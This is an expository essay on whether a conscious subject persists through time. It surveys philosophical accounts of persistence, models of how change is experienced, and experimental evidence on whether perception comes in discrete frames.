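That principle is hard to accept. If it is true, a stone thrown a second ago can't break a window now. Edwards accepted this because he thought God is the only real cause. According to LoLordo, many of his contemporaries worried about how a thing could act on something far away in space, but as far as she knows, nobody else worried about action at a distance in time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers today think an immediate cause must exist at the same time as its effect. But they needn't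 conclude that something outside the world keeps recreating it. Perhaps a stone needs nothing to keep it in existence, just as an object drifting through empty space needs nothing to keep it moving.

Causes alone don't settle whether a subject lasts. Vasubandhu and James both held that each thought helps cause the next, but neither inferred that a single subject has them all. A father helps cause his child to exist, but the child isn't the father. A physicalist can therefore appeal to causes to deny that experience starts again from nothing at each moment, but needs something more to show that one subject lasts.

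Many philosophers follow Hume in thinking that events of one kind regularly come after events of another, but that nothing in one event forces another to happen. If laws of nature are only regularities of this kind, Descartes was right that the parts of time are independent, since everything up to now could have been exactly as it was and nothing might have come next. But his conclusion that something must re-create me at each moment no longer follows, because if no event ever forces another to happen, there is no reason to look for something that forces me to exist now. On this view, one brain state regularly follows another, and nothing re-creates either of them.

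This view of laws often goes with *Humean Supervenience*, which says roughly that what is happening at each moment fixes all the facts. Whether I am the subject who was here a second ago would then depend on what each moment contains and on the pattern the moments form, with no deeper tie between them. This fits the no-further-fact claim well but doesn't support the new-subject claim, and it applies to stones as much as to people.

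The thesis also has trouble with motion. Imagine two perfectly uniform discs, one spinning on the spot and one at rest. At any given moment, both have the same kind of material in the same places, but only one is spinning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers take this kind of difficulty as a reason to think that the very same things exist at different times, so there is a fact about where each bit of the spinning disc has gone. Others say that the causal links between earlier and later states are facts over and above what each moment contains.

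### Three accounts of how things last

Whatever laws are, a physicalist needs some account of how a physical thing can exist at more than one time. One reason this is difficult is that things change. A banana is unripe on Monday and overripe on Friday, yet nothing can be both unripe and overripe. There are three main accounts:

- *Endurance*: a thing lasts by being wholly present at each time. The whole banana is there on Monday and again on Friday. It is unripe in relation to one day and overripe in relation to the other, just as you can be bigger than the Mona Lisa and smaller than the Louvre.
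- *Perdurance*: a thing lasts by having temporal parts, as a road has different parts in different towns. The banana has an unripe part on Monday and an overripe part on Friday, and the banana itself is the whole series.
- *Stage theory*: there are such temporal parts, but words like "banana" refer to a brief stage. Friday's banana was unripe on Monday only in the sense that an earlier stage, its *counterpart*, was unripe then.

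Suppose that a woman who has just stood up thinks, "I was sitting down a second ago." On the endurance account, the whole of her was sitting, and "the woman a second ago" just describes what she was like then. On the perdurance account, an earlier part of her was sitting. That part is distinct from the part now standing, as her feet are from her head, but both belong to one woman, who extends over perhaps ninety years. According to stage theory, the thing that was sitting is strictly distinct from the woman now standing. Her thought is still true, because having been sitting a second ago is just having a counterpart that was sitting then.

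Stage theory comes closest to the idea that a new subject keeps replacing the old one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a denial that ordinary things persist, while Hawley, in *How Things Persist*, defends it as an account of how they do. In her earlier paper *Jonathan Edwards's Argument Concerning Persistence* (2014), LoLordo argues that Edwards concluded that nothing persists, and that he was not a stage theorist or a believer in temporal parts of any kind.

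Even if stage theory is true, that doesn't show that physicalism implies the subject is replaced. Stage theorists apply their view to bananas and stones as well as people, and they rely on general puzzles, such as how things can change. Someone who believes in immaterial souls could say that souls have stages too. A physicalist also can't simply wait for physicists to decide between the accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that modern physics may seem friendlier to temporal parts, but that it is remarkably difficult to find a conclusive argument for them from physics.

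Some philosophers have found the theory of temporal parts absurd. Judith Jarvis Thomson called it "a crazy metaphysic". She argued that if she has held a piece of chalk for an hour, the theory implies that new chalk has been constantly coming into existence in her hand out of nothing. Believers in temporal parts can reply that the new chalk doesn't come from nothing, because the earlier parts of the chalk cause the later ones. Some add that it is no stranger for a thing to have different parts at different times than for a road to have different parts in different places.

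Another objection is that thinking and seeing take time. Duncan (2014), in *I Think, Therefore I Persist*, argues that it may take only a few milliseconds to think that two plus two is four, but that you haven't thought it unless you were there for the whole thought. In normal light, someone must look at a picture of a peach for about 40 milliseconds before they can recognise it. Duncan infers that whoever recognises the peach must already have existed for that long.

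A stage theorist could answer that one stage began the thought and another finished it, or that the light reached earlier stages, which passed on its effects. This answer works better for seeing than for thinking, because a later stage can use what an earlier stage took in, as a doctor can use a colleague's X-ray. For thinking, the stage theorist has to admit that no single subject thinks the whole thought. But even if Duncan is right, he has shown only that a subject lasts as long as a thought or a glance. Strawson could agree, since he holds that a subject lasts as long as its experience.

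Counting people is awkward for stage theorists as well. If Sam spends an hour alone in a room, stage theory seems to imply that a great many people have been in it. Some reply that we count stages as one person when they are counterparts of one another.

Many supporters of perdurance also believe that any collection of temporal parts makes up an object. If so, there is an object that consists of just the last second of the woman's life, and it seems to be as conscious as she is. It isn't obvious whether a headache during that second belongs to her or to the one-second object. Supporters of perdurance may say that only the longest-lasting object is a person and the others are parts of her. They could even agree with Strawson that a short-lived subject has each experience, and still say that one woman lives through all the experiences. On this view, she isn't replaced when one part of her ends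 and the next begins, just as a road isn't replaced when one mile of it ends and the next begins.

### Organisms and their atoms

These accounts explain how things last, but not what kind of thing we are. Animalists hold that we are biological organisms. Madden notes that Descartes and Hume reached their views about what we are by reflection, without relying on evidence about the outside world. Nobody could find out that way whether we are organisms or brains.

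An animalist can accept that each moment brings a new experience. On this view, an experience is something an animal undergoes, like a fever, and the animal still exists when the fever ends. The animal that hears the first note of a tune also hears the last, and it still exists in dreamless sleep, when it has no experience. Animalism is compatible with all three accounts of persistence, since an animal could have temporal parts or be a series of stages. But most people who say they are animals mean that they have existed for years.

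The best-known objection to animalism is about brain transplants. If surgeons put your brain into another body, many people think that you would go with it, while the animal would stay behind with an empty skull. Some animalists reply that an organism's mental life may matter to whether it survives, so the animal might go with its brain. Even if the objection is convincing, it supports the view that we are brains, or that memory and character make us the same people over time, and gives no reason to think that we last only a moment.

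Animals also constantly exchange matter with their surroundings, and people sometimes argue that this makes each of us a new person every few years. Edwards thought that most of the matter in a forty-year-old's body had probably changed scores of times since infancy. Most nerve cells in the outer layer of the brain last a lifetime, but they too keep replacing their molecules.

This turnover threatens a person's survival only if we combine physicalism with *mereological essentialism*, the view that nothing can survive the loss of any of its parts. Duncan imagines that an atom on the tip of your nose vanishes while you are thinking that two plus two is four. If you are wholly physical and mereological essentialism is true, you no longer exist by the end of the thought. But you did finish it, so at least one of the two views must be false. A physicalist can easily give up mereological essentialism,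 which few people would accept even about a cup that has lost its handle.

Descartes's standard for the human body was almost as strict. In the synopsis of the *Meditations*, he says that a body is no longer the same if any of its parts changes shape, whereas a mind stays the same however much its thoughts change. A physicalist who agreed with him about bodies would have to say that we are constantly ceasing to exist. But no ship or oak could meet his standard, or Hume's standard of perfect identity.

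Atomic turnover wouldn't bring a new subject for each experience. In the half second that a note lasts, a brain keeps nearly all its atoms. If losing one atom ends a subject, then subjects end far more often than notes do, and if a subject can survive losing a few atoms, it will easily survive the whole tune. An argument from turnover also implies that stones last much longer than people, since an undisturbed stone may keep nearly all its atoms for centuries. The original argument, which was about activity, did not imply this difference.

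### Lasting and momentary subjects, with and without physicalism

Physicalists disagree among themselves about how long a subject lasts, and so do their opponents. J. J. C. Smart, who argued in 1959 that experiences are brain processes, also believed in temporal parts, so on his view a person can be wholly physical and last for a lifetime. Edwards denied that matter exists. LoLordo explains that Edwards thought the material world exists only in minds and that God is the only real substance.

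| | The subject lasts | The subject is momentary |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalist | J. J. C. Smart: a person is a physical thing with earlier and later parts | Galen Strawson: each experience is a brief surge of brain activity and has its own subject |
| Not a physicalist | René Descartes: a mind is always thinking and may last for ever | Jonathan Edwards: God produces everything anew at each moment, including minds |

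## Can an experience exist in a single instant?

People who think that a new subject takes over at each moment rarely say how long a moment lasts. It could be a fraction of a second, or an instant with no duration, such as exactly noon. If an experience can exist in an instant, there could be a complete experience at every point in time, and their view might require a subject for each one. If an experience takes time, its subject must last at least that long.

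### Hearing one note give way to another

Suppose a pianist plays a C and then a D. A listener hears both notes in turn, but she also seems to hear the C *give way* to the D. William James thought this was something extra, because "a succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) illustrates the difference with an example of Dainton's. Five people stand in a line, facing a tennis match with their eyes shut. One after another, they open their eyes for a moment. Together they have had five successive experiences of the match, but none of them has seen the ball move.

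James thought we can hear or see a change because the present we experience is not an instant. He took the term *specious present* from E. R. Clay and used it for the short span of time we seem to experience all at once as now. All the notes in a bar of a song may seem present to a listener, and a meteor's whole path may seem present to someone watching the sky. James compared the specious present to a rainbow on a waterfall, which stays the same while the water rushes through it.

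Philosophers have proposed three main models of how we experience change. They disagree about what exists at a single instant.

On the *cinematic model*, a complete experience exists at each instant, or within a very short time, like a still photograph. Thomas Reid held a view of this kind. He thought that we can sense only what is happening at the present instant, so strictly speaking nobody sees a thing move without the help of memory. Since he also believed in a permanent self, he evidently didn't think that momentary experiences need momentary subjects.

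The contemporary philosopher Philippe Chuard accepts that we *seem* to see movement. He thinks a series of experiences, each like a still image, gives this impression because each differs only slightly from the last, we remember the earlier ones, and we don't notice small gaps. A common objection is that memories are much fainter than sounds, so when a D follows a C, adding a memory of the C to the sound of the D doesn't seem to produce what the listener hears. Pointing out that films also consist of stills doesn't answer the objection, because those stills are on the screen, and the viewer has an experience of movement, which is what Chuard has to explain.

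On the *retentional model*, a complete experience also exists at each instant, but it presents a short stretch of time. Similarly, a weather map can show an hour of a storm's progress even though the whole map exists at once. When the listener hears the D, she is still aware of the C as just past. But if she is aware of both notes at the same instant, it isn't obvious why she doesn't hear a chord. *Consciousness Time and Memory* traces this worry to the German philosopher Edmund Husserl. Supporters of the model answer that she no longer hears the C, but is aware of it in a different way.

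On the *extensional model*, which Dainton defends, the experience itself takes time, as a sneeze does. Its earlier part is hearing the C and its later part is hearing the D, so a single instant contains only a slice of the experience.

The cinematic and retentional models both divide the stream of consciousness into separate experiences, but these don't necessarily come one right after another. If there is an experience at every instant, there are always more between any two, just as there are always more fractions between a third and a half. No experience then has a next one, so this is not the frames claim.

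If extended experiences followed one another without overlapping, a listener could hear changes within each experience but not from one to the next. Dainton avoids this by saying that neighbouring experiences overlap. Extensionalists still have to explain what joins hearing the C and hearing the D into one experience, a challenge that *A problem for extensional theories of time-consciousness* (2021) calls the "glue-problem".

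Retentionalists usually assume that someone who is aware of a succession must be aware of all of it at one moment. Phillips (2014) rejects this assumption in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*. He suggests watching a traffic light change from amber to red and asking which experience came first. Nearly everyone will say the experience of amber, so it is natural to think that experiences occur in the same order as the events they present. A retentionalist can reply that we know the order of the lights and assume that our experiences had the same order.

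### Why a physicalist might expect experiences to take time

Many people find it hard to imagine an experience with no duration. It is hard to make sense of a person who exists only for an instant and is in agony. Strawson assumes that experience takes time.

Physicalists have a further reason to think that an experience can't exist in a single instant. According to the *Temporal Identity Principle*, an experience occupies exactly the same stretch of time as the physical activity that corresponds to it. Identity theorists have to accept this principle, because if hearing a C *is* the firing of certain nerve cells, the hearing lasts exactly as long as the firing. Even a single nerve impulse takes about a millisecond.

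Physicalists who say only that experiences occur in virtue of brain activity could reject the principle, but they would need a reason. A party, for example, exists in virtue of what the guests are doing and lasts exactly as long as they are doing it. Dualists have more freedom, because they can say that brain activity causes an experience that comes at the end of the activity or just afterwards.

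The argument that experiences take time depends on both the principle and the claim that experiences correspond to processes in the brain, such as the firing of nerve cells. A nerve cell also has a particular voltage at every instant, and if experiences corresponded to states of this kind, they would be instantaneous too.

The American philosopher Geoffrey Lee accepts the Temporal Identity Principle but rejects the extensional model, which may seem the right one for physicalists if experiences take time. In *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014), he argues that the way the brain represents time supports a view on which experiences are "temporally unstructured atoms". Such an experience can last for a while, but when someone hears two notes, its earlier part is not an experience of the earlier note. Similarly, if a screen shows the words "first C, then D" for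 half a second, the first half of the display isn't about the C and the second half isn't about the D. If Lee is right, the stream of consciousness consists of separate experiences, each of which takes time.

### A minimum length and an endless past

*Experience and Time*, by the philosophers Builes and Impagnatiello, argues that the idea that experiences have a minimum length leads to an absurd conclusion. The idea is natural if nerve cells need a certain time to do anything. The argument is about *basic* experiences, which a person doesn't have just by having others. You hear a song by hearing its chords, so hearing the song isn't basic, but hearing one of the chords may be. Suppose that no basic experience lasts less than 0.1 seconds.

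Builes and Impagnatiello describe a case in which you are staring at a bright red wall while a perfect duplicate of you stares at an identical wall in an identical room. Nothing unusual happens to you, but a bomb destroys your duplicate's room just after noon. They think your duplicate was clearly conscious at noon, because nothing strange had happened in that room by then. They then suppose that the bomb had only a 50 per cent chance of going off. If your duplicate's consciousness at noon depended on whether the bomb went off, there would be a 50 per cent chance at noon that your duplicate was already conscious, which is very hard to believe.

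They conclude that being conscious now can't depend wholly on the future. If you are conscious at noon, some experience that doesn't extend past noon must be enough to make you so. You may also be having an experience that began 0.05 seconds before noon and will end 0.05 seconds after it, as long as you would be conscious at noon without it. But together with the minimum length, this has a surprising result:

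1. You are conscious at noon.
2. So you are having an experience that does not extend past noon and is enough to make you conscious then.
3. That experience lasts at least 0.1 seconds, so you were already conscious 0.1 seconds before noon.
4. By the same reasoning, you were conscious 0.2 seconds before noon, and 0.3 seconds before noon, and so on without end.

Ten steps take you back a second, and about 25 billion take you back eighty years. Enough steps would mean that you were conscious before the Big Bang. Because the steps leave no gaps, they would also mean that you have never slept without dreaming. A smaller minimum doesn't avoid these conclusions, because it only makes the steps shorter.

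The problem is easier to see when consciousness is just beginning. Suppose a woman wakes from dreamless sleep and her first experience lasts 0.1 seconds. Halfway through, she seems to be conscious. But the only experience that could make her conscious is not over yet, and if she died at that instant, she would never have had it. So whether she is conscious halfway through seems to depend on whether she lives for another 0.05 seconds.

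She would not have this problem if experiences took time but could be as short as you like. At any moment after seven, however soon, she could already have had an experience shorter than the time that had passed. Builes and Impagnatiello doubt that anyone has a good reason to hold this view, since brain processes and the changes we notice take some minimum amount of time.

The argument also resembles the puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain isn't a heap. Perhaps consciousness also begins gradually, with no exact time at which the woman becomes conscious. Builes and Impagnatiello reply that many philosophers think consciousness is like a light, which can be bright or dim but is always either on or off. They add that vagueness about how long experiences last makes little difference, because anyone who believes in a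 minimum length can agree that there is some tiny length that every experience exceeds.

A physicalist can reject the comparison with a light. If consciousness is a biological process like digestion, it need not start at an exact instant. Builes and Impagnatiello think this kind of view is the best option for people who want to hold that experiences have a minimum length. So their argument is strongest against people who think consciousness is a basic feature of the world, or at least that there is always a definite answer to whether someone is conscious.

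### The batsman and the rabbit

Phillips has another way out because he holds a *holist* view of experience, on which stretches of experience lasting about half a second are more basic than the instants within them. What is true of someone at an instant is true because of the longer stretch that surrounds it. For example, a batsman may take half a second to see a cricket ball travel the length of the pitch. He doesn't have the complete experience at any single instant, but at each instant he is in the middle of it. Matthew Soteriou, whom Builes and Impagnatiello also count as a holist, similarly emphasises that perceptual experience is like a process.

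On this view, the woman is conscious 0.05 seconds after seven because she is in the middle of her first experience. A holist can say that she would still have been conscious then if the ceiling had fallen and killed her. The minimum length applies to the experiences people actually have, so it doesn't rule out a shorter one in that case. In the same way, your duplicate is conscious at noon because of an experience that the bomb cuts short, and you are conscious then because of a different experience that continues past noon.

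Builes and Impagnatiello object that this doesn't remove the dependence on the future. You and your duplicate are physically identical until noon, so only what happens afterwards could explain why you were having different experiences before then. Which experience you are having still depends on the future, even though whether you are conscious no longer does. The holist also has to deny that two people whose bodies and brains match perfectly throughout a period must have the same experiences during it.

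A physicalist can accept this. Supervenience requires a physical difference wherever there is a mental difference, and here there is one, although it comes slightly later. A holist could even keep the dependence claim, which says that an experience depends on physical activity at *or around* the time it occurs. But it is still strange that events after noon could help determine what someone was experiencing before noon.

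Phillips thinks his view helps to explain an illusion called the *cutaneous rabbit*. A device gives a person's arm fifteen very brief taps in quick succession, five at the wrist, five 10 centimetres further up and five another 10 centimetres up. The person feels the taps spread out fairly evenly from the wrist up the arm, as if a small animal were hopping along it. The illusion works best with gaps of 40 to 60 milliseconds between taps. But if the device stops after the first five taps, the person feels all of them at the wrist. So where someone feels the second tap seems to depend on taps that come later.

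Dainton explains the illusion by a delay. If experience lags behind events, the brain has already received the later taps by the time the person feels the second one, so that feeling doesn't depend on future events. Phillips worries that the delay might have to exceed 300 milliseconds, which seems too long given how fast people can make conscious responses, though he admits that the evidence is controversial. His own account needs no delay, because he thinks the feeling of the second tap has a location only as part of a longer stretch of experience.

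Suppose a coin toss after the fifth tap decides whether the device continues. If the person feels each tap without delay, then when they feel the second tap, its felt location on the arm is not yet settled. Someone who thinks your duplicate must already be either conscious or not conscious at noon will probably find this just as hard to believe. If there is a delay, the coin has landed before the person feels anything, and the illusion doesn't support holism.

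### A frozen duplicate in pain

Builes and Impagnatiello conclude that basic experiences are instantaneous and that your physical state at an instant fixes what you experience at that instant. They argue that a particle has other basic features, such as mass and charge, at each instant, and that it would be odd if a basic feature needed exactly 173 milliseconds to exist. This comparison will not persuade most physicalists, who don't think experience is a basic feature like charge.

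Their view also seems to imply that a frozen person could feel pain. If your physical state at an instant is enough for pain, then a perfect copy of you at one instant of a bad toothache, with every particle fixed in place for ever, should be in pain for ever. Builes and Impagnatiello answer that such a copy is impossible. They think that physical things have powers that make certain effects follow, so anything with your exact physical state would go on changing as you do. This answer requires rejecting the Humean view that any state could come after any other.

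They say the strongest objection to their view is that the brain processes scientists link to experience all seem to take time. They reply that scientists mostly learn about experiences from what people notice and report, and people can't notice or report features of their experience that are too brief. Experiments would therefore miss instantaneous experiences even if we had them. This reply weakens the evidence against their view, but it gives no reason to believe the view.

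Even if they are right, subjects need not be instantaneous. A stone has a temperature at every instant, and the same stone has all those temperatures.

### Keeping the past in the present

In *Consciousness breaks from the physical world by keeping the past alive*, Lyu Zhou draws the more radical conclusion that the way we experience change shows that consciousness isn't physical. When something physical changes, its earlier state is gone. But when we hear a melody, the note that has just ended is somehow still present in our experience. Zhou concludes that present consciousness is like a short movie.

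One of Zhou's arguments is that instants have no duration, so adding them together can't produce a stream that lasts, because any number of zeros adds up to zero. But in standard mathematics, a line a centimetre long consists entirely of points that have no length. The rule about zeros applies to lengths that we can add up one by one, and a line has too many points for that. Zhou may still be right that a stream of consciousness doesn't consist of instants, but he needs a different reason.

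Zhou's main argument is about parts and wholes. He thinks we can divide the short movie into briefer parts only in thought. We never experience one of the parts by itself, and it can't exist without the whole. But the parts of a physical thing can outlast the whole. If someone smashes a stone, the stone is gone but the pieces remain, and the same is true of a tree, a car or a brain. He concludes that consciousness can't be a physical system.

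A physicalist can begin by pointing out that a brain's present state depends on its earlier states and carries traces of them. King and Wyart (2021), in *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events at Each Instant*, recorded electrical activity in people's brains while they watched about 5,000 images in fast sequences. They could detect each image in the activity for about a second, and they found that the brain represented several images at every instant.

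A present state can carry traces of earlier inputs without storing copies of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Temporal Consciousness* describes the philosopher Tim van Gelder's idea about artificial neural networks that learn to recognise sounds. The state of such a network partway through a sound depends on everything it has received so far, so two networks receiving the same note can be in different states if they received different notes before it.

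Zhou could reply that a trace of the past is not an experience of the past. A tree's rings carry traces of old droughts, but the tree isn't aware of them. This is fair, and the physicalist still has to explain why some traces in the brain make us hear a note as just past. But it is also hard to explain why any brain activity comes with experience. The extra claim that physical things keep nothing of their past is false.

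Traces don't answer the argument about parts and wholes, but Zhou's examples are all objects, and a physicalist may think that an experience is a process. A brain rhythm of ten cycles a second takes a tenth of a second to complete one. We can describe its state at an instant, but an instant is too short to contain a rhythm. If experiences are like rhythms, their briefest parts may be abstractions in much the way Zhou describes. Zhou could answer that the electrical events within a cycle might occur without the rest of it, whereas part of an experience could not occur alone.

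Experience probably does not differ from a rhythm in this way. If the ceiling had killed the waking woman halfway through her first experience, it is natural to think that she would have been conscious until then. Zhou could say, as a holist would, that she would have had a shorter, complete experience rather than half of the longer one. But we can say the same about the rhythm. If it had stopped halfway through its only cycle, there would have been a brief, complete electrical change rather than half of a rhythm.

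## Does the brain produce experience in separate frames?

Experiments might settle whether experience comes in separate episodes, as the frames claim holds, or as an unbroken process. Scientists have argued about this since the nineteenth century, but much of the evidence they cite is about something else. People often confuse three things that the brain might do:

- It might *sample rhythmically*, taking in more at some moments than at others.
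- It might *integrate over a window*, combining whatever arrives during a short stretch of time, so that two events can end up as one.
- It might produce *separate experiences*, one after another, perhaps with gaps between them.

The brain could both sample and integrate without leaving any gaps in experience. Similarly, a weather station could measure the temperature once a minute and average the readings every hour, while a screen showed the latest average all day without going blank. The frames claim doesn't require gaps either, since one episode could follow another directly, like the pictures in a slide show.

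### A wheel that seems to turn backwards

In 2003, the neuroscientists Rufin VanRullen and Christof Koch concluded that there was no hard evidence that perception comes in frames, but nobody could rule it out. VanRullen (2016) argued that a large body of research since then, including studies of how people see spinning wheels, had supported the idea.

On film, a wagon's wheels can seem to turn backwards. Suppose the spokes are 30 degrees apart and the wheel turns 27 degrees between frames. Each spoke is then 3 degrees short of where its neighbour was, and because the spokes look alike, the viewer sees the wheel turn back by 3 degrees. People sometimes see the same reversal when they watch a real wheel in steady light. If the brain took something like film frames, that would explain the reversal.

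The psychologist Peter White reviews experiments on this question in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?* (2018). In 2005, VanRullen and colleagues showed people a spinning disc with black and white spokes. People most often reported seeing it reverse direction when black and white alternated at any given spot about ten times a second. The researchers took this as a sign that attention samples the scene every 50 to 100 milliseconds. This peak in reports disappeared when they gave people a distracting task. A year later, VanRullen's group linked the illusion to brain activity at about 13 hertz (cycles a second).

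White thinks this is poor evidence for frames. Even at the speed that worked best, people saw the illusion on no more than 30 per cent of trials, and only after watching for at least 14 seconds. If the brain were producing frames all the time, the illusion should be more common and start sooner. When people watched two patterns at once, one sometimes seemed to reverse while the other did not, which is hard to explain if a single frame covers everything a person sees. The best speed also depended on the pattern, at about 10 Hz for light and dark greys but 5 Hz for red and green. Perhaps attention is too slow to track individual spokes, so people mistake one spoke for its neighbour.

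VanRullen also relied on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. People are more likely to notice a very faint flash at some points in the cycle of a brain rhythm than at others, most clearly for rhythms of about 7 Hz and 10 or 11 Hz. *The Rhythmic Embodied Perception Framework of breath, brain, and perception* (2026) still cites such findings to support the view that perception fluctuates rhythmically.

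But according to White, the point in the cycle accounts for only 10 to 20 per cent of the variation in what people perceive. An effect that small is evidence of rhythmic sampling, not of gaps in experience. People may perceive a faint stimulus more readily at some points in the cycle and still have experiences throughout it.

### Does the alpha rhythm set the length of a frame?

The alpha rhythm is a pattern of electrical activity, strongest at the back of the head, that repeats 7 to 13 times a second, so one cycle lasts about 77 to 143 milliseconds. Some scientists think the brain merges signals that arrive within one cycle and keeps apart signals that arrive in different cycles. If so, people with faster alpha rhythms should be better at telling apart events that are close together in time.

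In 2015, Samaha and Postle found that people with faster alpha rhythms could tell two flashes apart at shorter gaps. Other researchers have replicated the result, but *Alpha-band oscillations and visual temporal resolution* (2024) reports only a partial replication. The test is also hard to interpret, because a person who reports one flash may have merged the two or missed one. A critical review, *Alpha Oscillations and Temporal Binding Windows in Perception* (2024), describes the evidence as contentious and notes that researchers have analysed their data in very different ways. It recommends experiments that test whether changing the speed of the rhythm changes what people merge.

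Another line of research uses the *flash-lag effect*. A rod sweeps round like the hand of a clock, and a second rod flashes in line with it, but people see the flash lagging behind. In 2018, Schneider explained this with frames. In his model, people see the moving rod where it is at the end of a frame, and the flash where it appeared. If a frame lasts 100 milliseconds and the flash comes at a random point within it, the frame ends 50 milliseconds later on average. A rod that turns 180 degrees a second would move 9 degrees in that time, so people should see it about 9 degrees ahead of the flash. Schneider suggested that the frames might correspond to alpha cycles.

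In *Visual Entrainment at 10 Hz Causes Periodic Modulation* (2019), Chota and VanRullen reported that a display pulsing ten times a second made the size of the flash-lag effect rise and fall at the same rate. They took this as causal evidence for sampling, though they acknowledged that the effects of brain rhythms on perception are often very small.

Schneider's model also covers the *Fröhlich effect*, in which a moving object seems to first appear partway along its path instead of where it started. If the same frames cause both illusions, people with longer frames should show a larger effect in both. Morrow and Samaha (2021), in *No evidence for a single oscillator underlying discrete visual percepts*, found a correlation of −0.008 between the two effects, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Their sample was too small to rule out a moderate correlation, but a larger study by Cottier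 and colleagues also found a correlation close to zero.

In *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism*, Cottier, Turner and colleagues (2025) measured eight illusions of this kind in 61 people and recorded each person's alpha rhythm at rest. The speed of the rhythm did not predict the size of any of the illusions. This counts against the idea that alpha cycles are the frames in Schneider's model. However, the researchers did not record the rhythm while people watched the illusions, so they could not tell whether it affected the illusions from moment to moment.

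### Lines that merge without anyone noticing

Michael Herzog's laboratory in Lausanne has found that the brain can merge events separated by much more than one alpha cycle. In its main experiment, called *sequential metacontrast*, a short vertical line appears in the middle of a screen for a few hundredths of a second. Pairs of lines follow, each pair further out than the last, so that people see two streams of lines moving apart. The researchers can shift the lower half of a line slightly to the left or right, which is called an *offset*.

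The later lines prevent people from seeing the central line. But if the central line has an offset, the whole stream seems to have it, even though all the other lines are straight. If a later line has an offset in the opposite direction, the two offsets merge, and people cannot report them separately. This happens with offsets up to about 450 milliseconds apart.

Whether offsets merge depends on more than how close together they are. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024) report in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted* that when offsets appear at 0, 290 and 450 milliseconds, the first two merge, but people can report the third separately. If the brain just blended each offset with its neighbours, the last two should merge most easily, since they are only 160 milliseconds apart. The researchers therefore think that a window opens when the stream begins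 and closes before the last offset arrives.

Vogelsang and colleagues tried to interrupt the window. They showed eight people a ring in the middle of the stream, and the offsets merged as before. They showed sixteen others a flash just before the stream, to test whether it would open a window that closed partway through the stream. The flash made no difference, which surprised them. Either the stream opened a new window, or the flash's window was much shorter or longer than usual.

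With a third group of twelve, they removed three of the early lines, which left a gap in the stream. The central line had an offset, a later line had the opposite offset, and a line about half a second into the stream had the original offset again. People can normally report the last offset because it falls into a second window. If the gap had closed the first window and opened a new one, the last two offsets would have shared the new window, and people would have had trouble reporting the last one. They could still report it, which suggests that the gap did not start a new window. Earlier work had shown that a gap does stop the offsets before and after it from merging, so two offsets can fall into the same window without merging.

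Whether offsets merge also depends on how a person sees the stream. In *Investigating the relationship between subjective perception and unconscious feature integration*, Vogelsang, Menétrey and colleagues (2024) coloured one of the offset lines red. The later red line's offset merged with the central one for people who saw that line as part of the stream, and merged less for people who saw it as separate. A brain rhythm that cut time into regular slices would not by itself produce this difference.

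In *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026) used EEG to record the brain activity of 18 people as they watched these streams. People correctly reported the direction of a single offset 70 per cent of the time. With two opposite offsets, they were right 47 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

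But a computer program could identify from the recordings which line had an offset, starting about 200 milliseconds after that line appeared. It could also distinguish whether the second of two opposite offsets had come early or late. The activity it used was strongest at the back of the head. A different pattern, centred further forward, later replaced this activity and distinguished people's correct answers from their mistakes. When only the central line had an offset, the change came about 360 milliseconds after the stream began.

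Menétrey and colleagues suggest that this change marks the shift from unconscious processing to the merged result that people see. The study is good evidence that the brain tracks timing that people can't report, but weaker evidence about when they have the experience. The later pattern may come from deciding how to answer, and the researchers point out that a brain signal need not happen at the same time as the experience, just as a neuron that encodes red is not itself red. People also had to choose between "left" and "right", so we don't know whether they saw a straight line or one with a slight offset.

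### Herzog's two-stage model

Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, explained results of this kind with a two-stage model. In the unconscious stage, which can last up to 400 milliseconds, the brain analyses sensory input almost continuously and in fine detail. In the conscious stage, the finished result, or *percept*, becomes conscious all at once.

On this model, if a green line appears on a screen for 50 milliseconds, a person sees it only after it has disappeared. The brain labels the line's duration in the same way as its color, and both labels become conscious together. The experience of the line need not last 50 milliseconds, just as saying "I was away for a fortnight" doesn't take a fortnight. This is a version of the retentional model, on which a brief experience can present a longer stretch of time.

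Herzog and colleagues compare the brain to a digital watch, in which a crystal vibrates very fast but the display changes only once a minute. Unlike the display's changes, percepts come at irregular intervals, because each one arises when the brain's unconscious analysis settles into a stable state.

The model avoids a problem with simple snapshots. People can see movement between two flashes only 3 milliseconds apart, but they often judge two discs shown about 40 milliseconds apart to be simultaneous. A camera that took a picture every 40 milliseconds would miss the movement, and a much faster one would record the discs at different times. Herzog and colleagues think both results reflect unconscious processing, not how long a percept lasts. They think the same of brain rhythms and the reversing wheel, so they reject much of VanRullen's evidence for discrete perception, although they too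 believe that perception is discrete.

One piece of their own evidence is the *colour phi* illusion. A disc of one colour flashes, then a disc of another colour flashes nearby, and people see a single disc move across and change colour on the way. They can't see the second colour before the second disc appears, so the brain must construct the movement afterwards. In another experiment, two lines with opposite offsets flashed one after the other in the same place, for 60 milliseconds in all, and people saw a single line. A magnetic pulse to the back of the head could change which offset dominated, even when it came 400 milliseconds after the lines appeared.

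These experiments support the idea that what people see takes shape late. But experience could be late without being discrete. A television station that delays a live show by a few seconds can cut things out without breaking up the broadcast. Herzog and colleagues reply that if the brain simply blended its input over time, people would see the first offset, then a mixture, then the second, but they see one unchanging offset. This rules out a simple blend, but not a continuous experience that begins only after the brain has finished editing.

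Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, object that the model leaves out the feeling that time flows. Herzog and two other colleagues had written that an experience of motion only seems to extend in time. Kent and Wittmann reply that a theory of experience has to explain how things seem. They think the brain processes information in brief, separate, unconscious units and combines them into something like James's specious present, lasting up to about three seconds.

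### A test of two theories of consciousness

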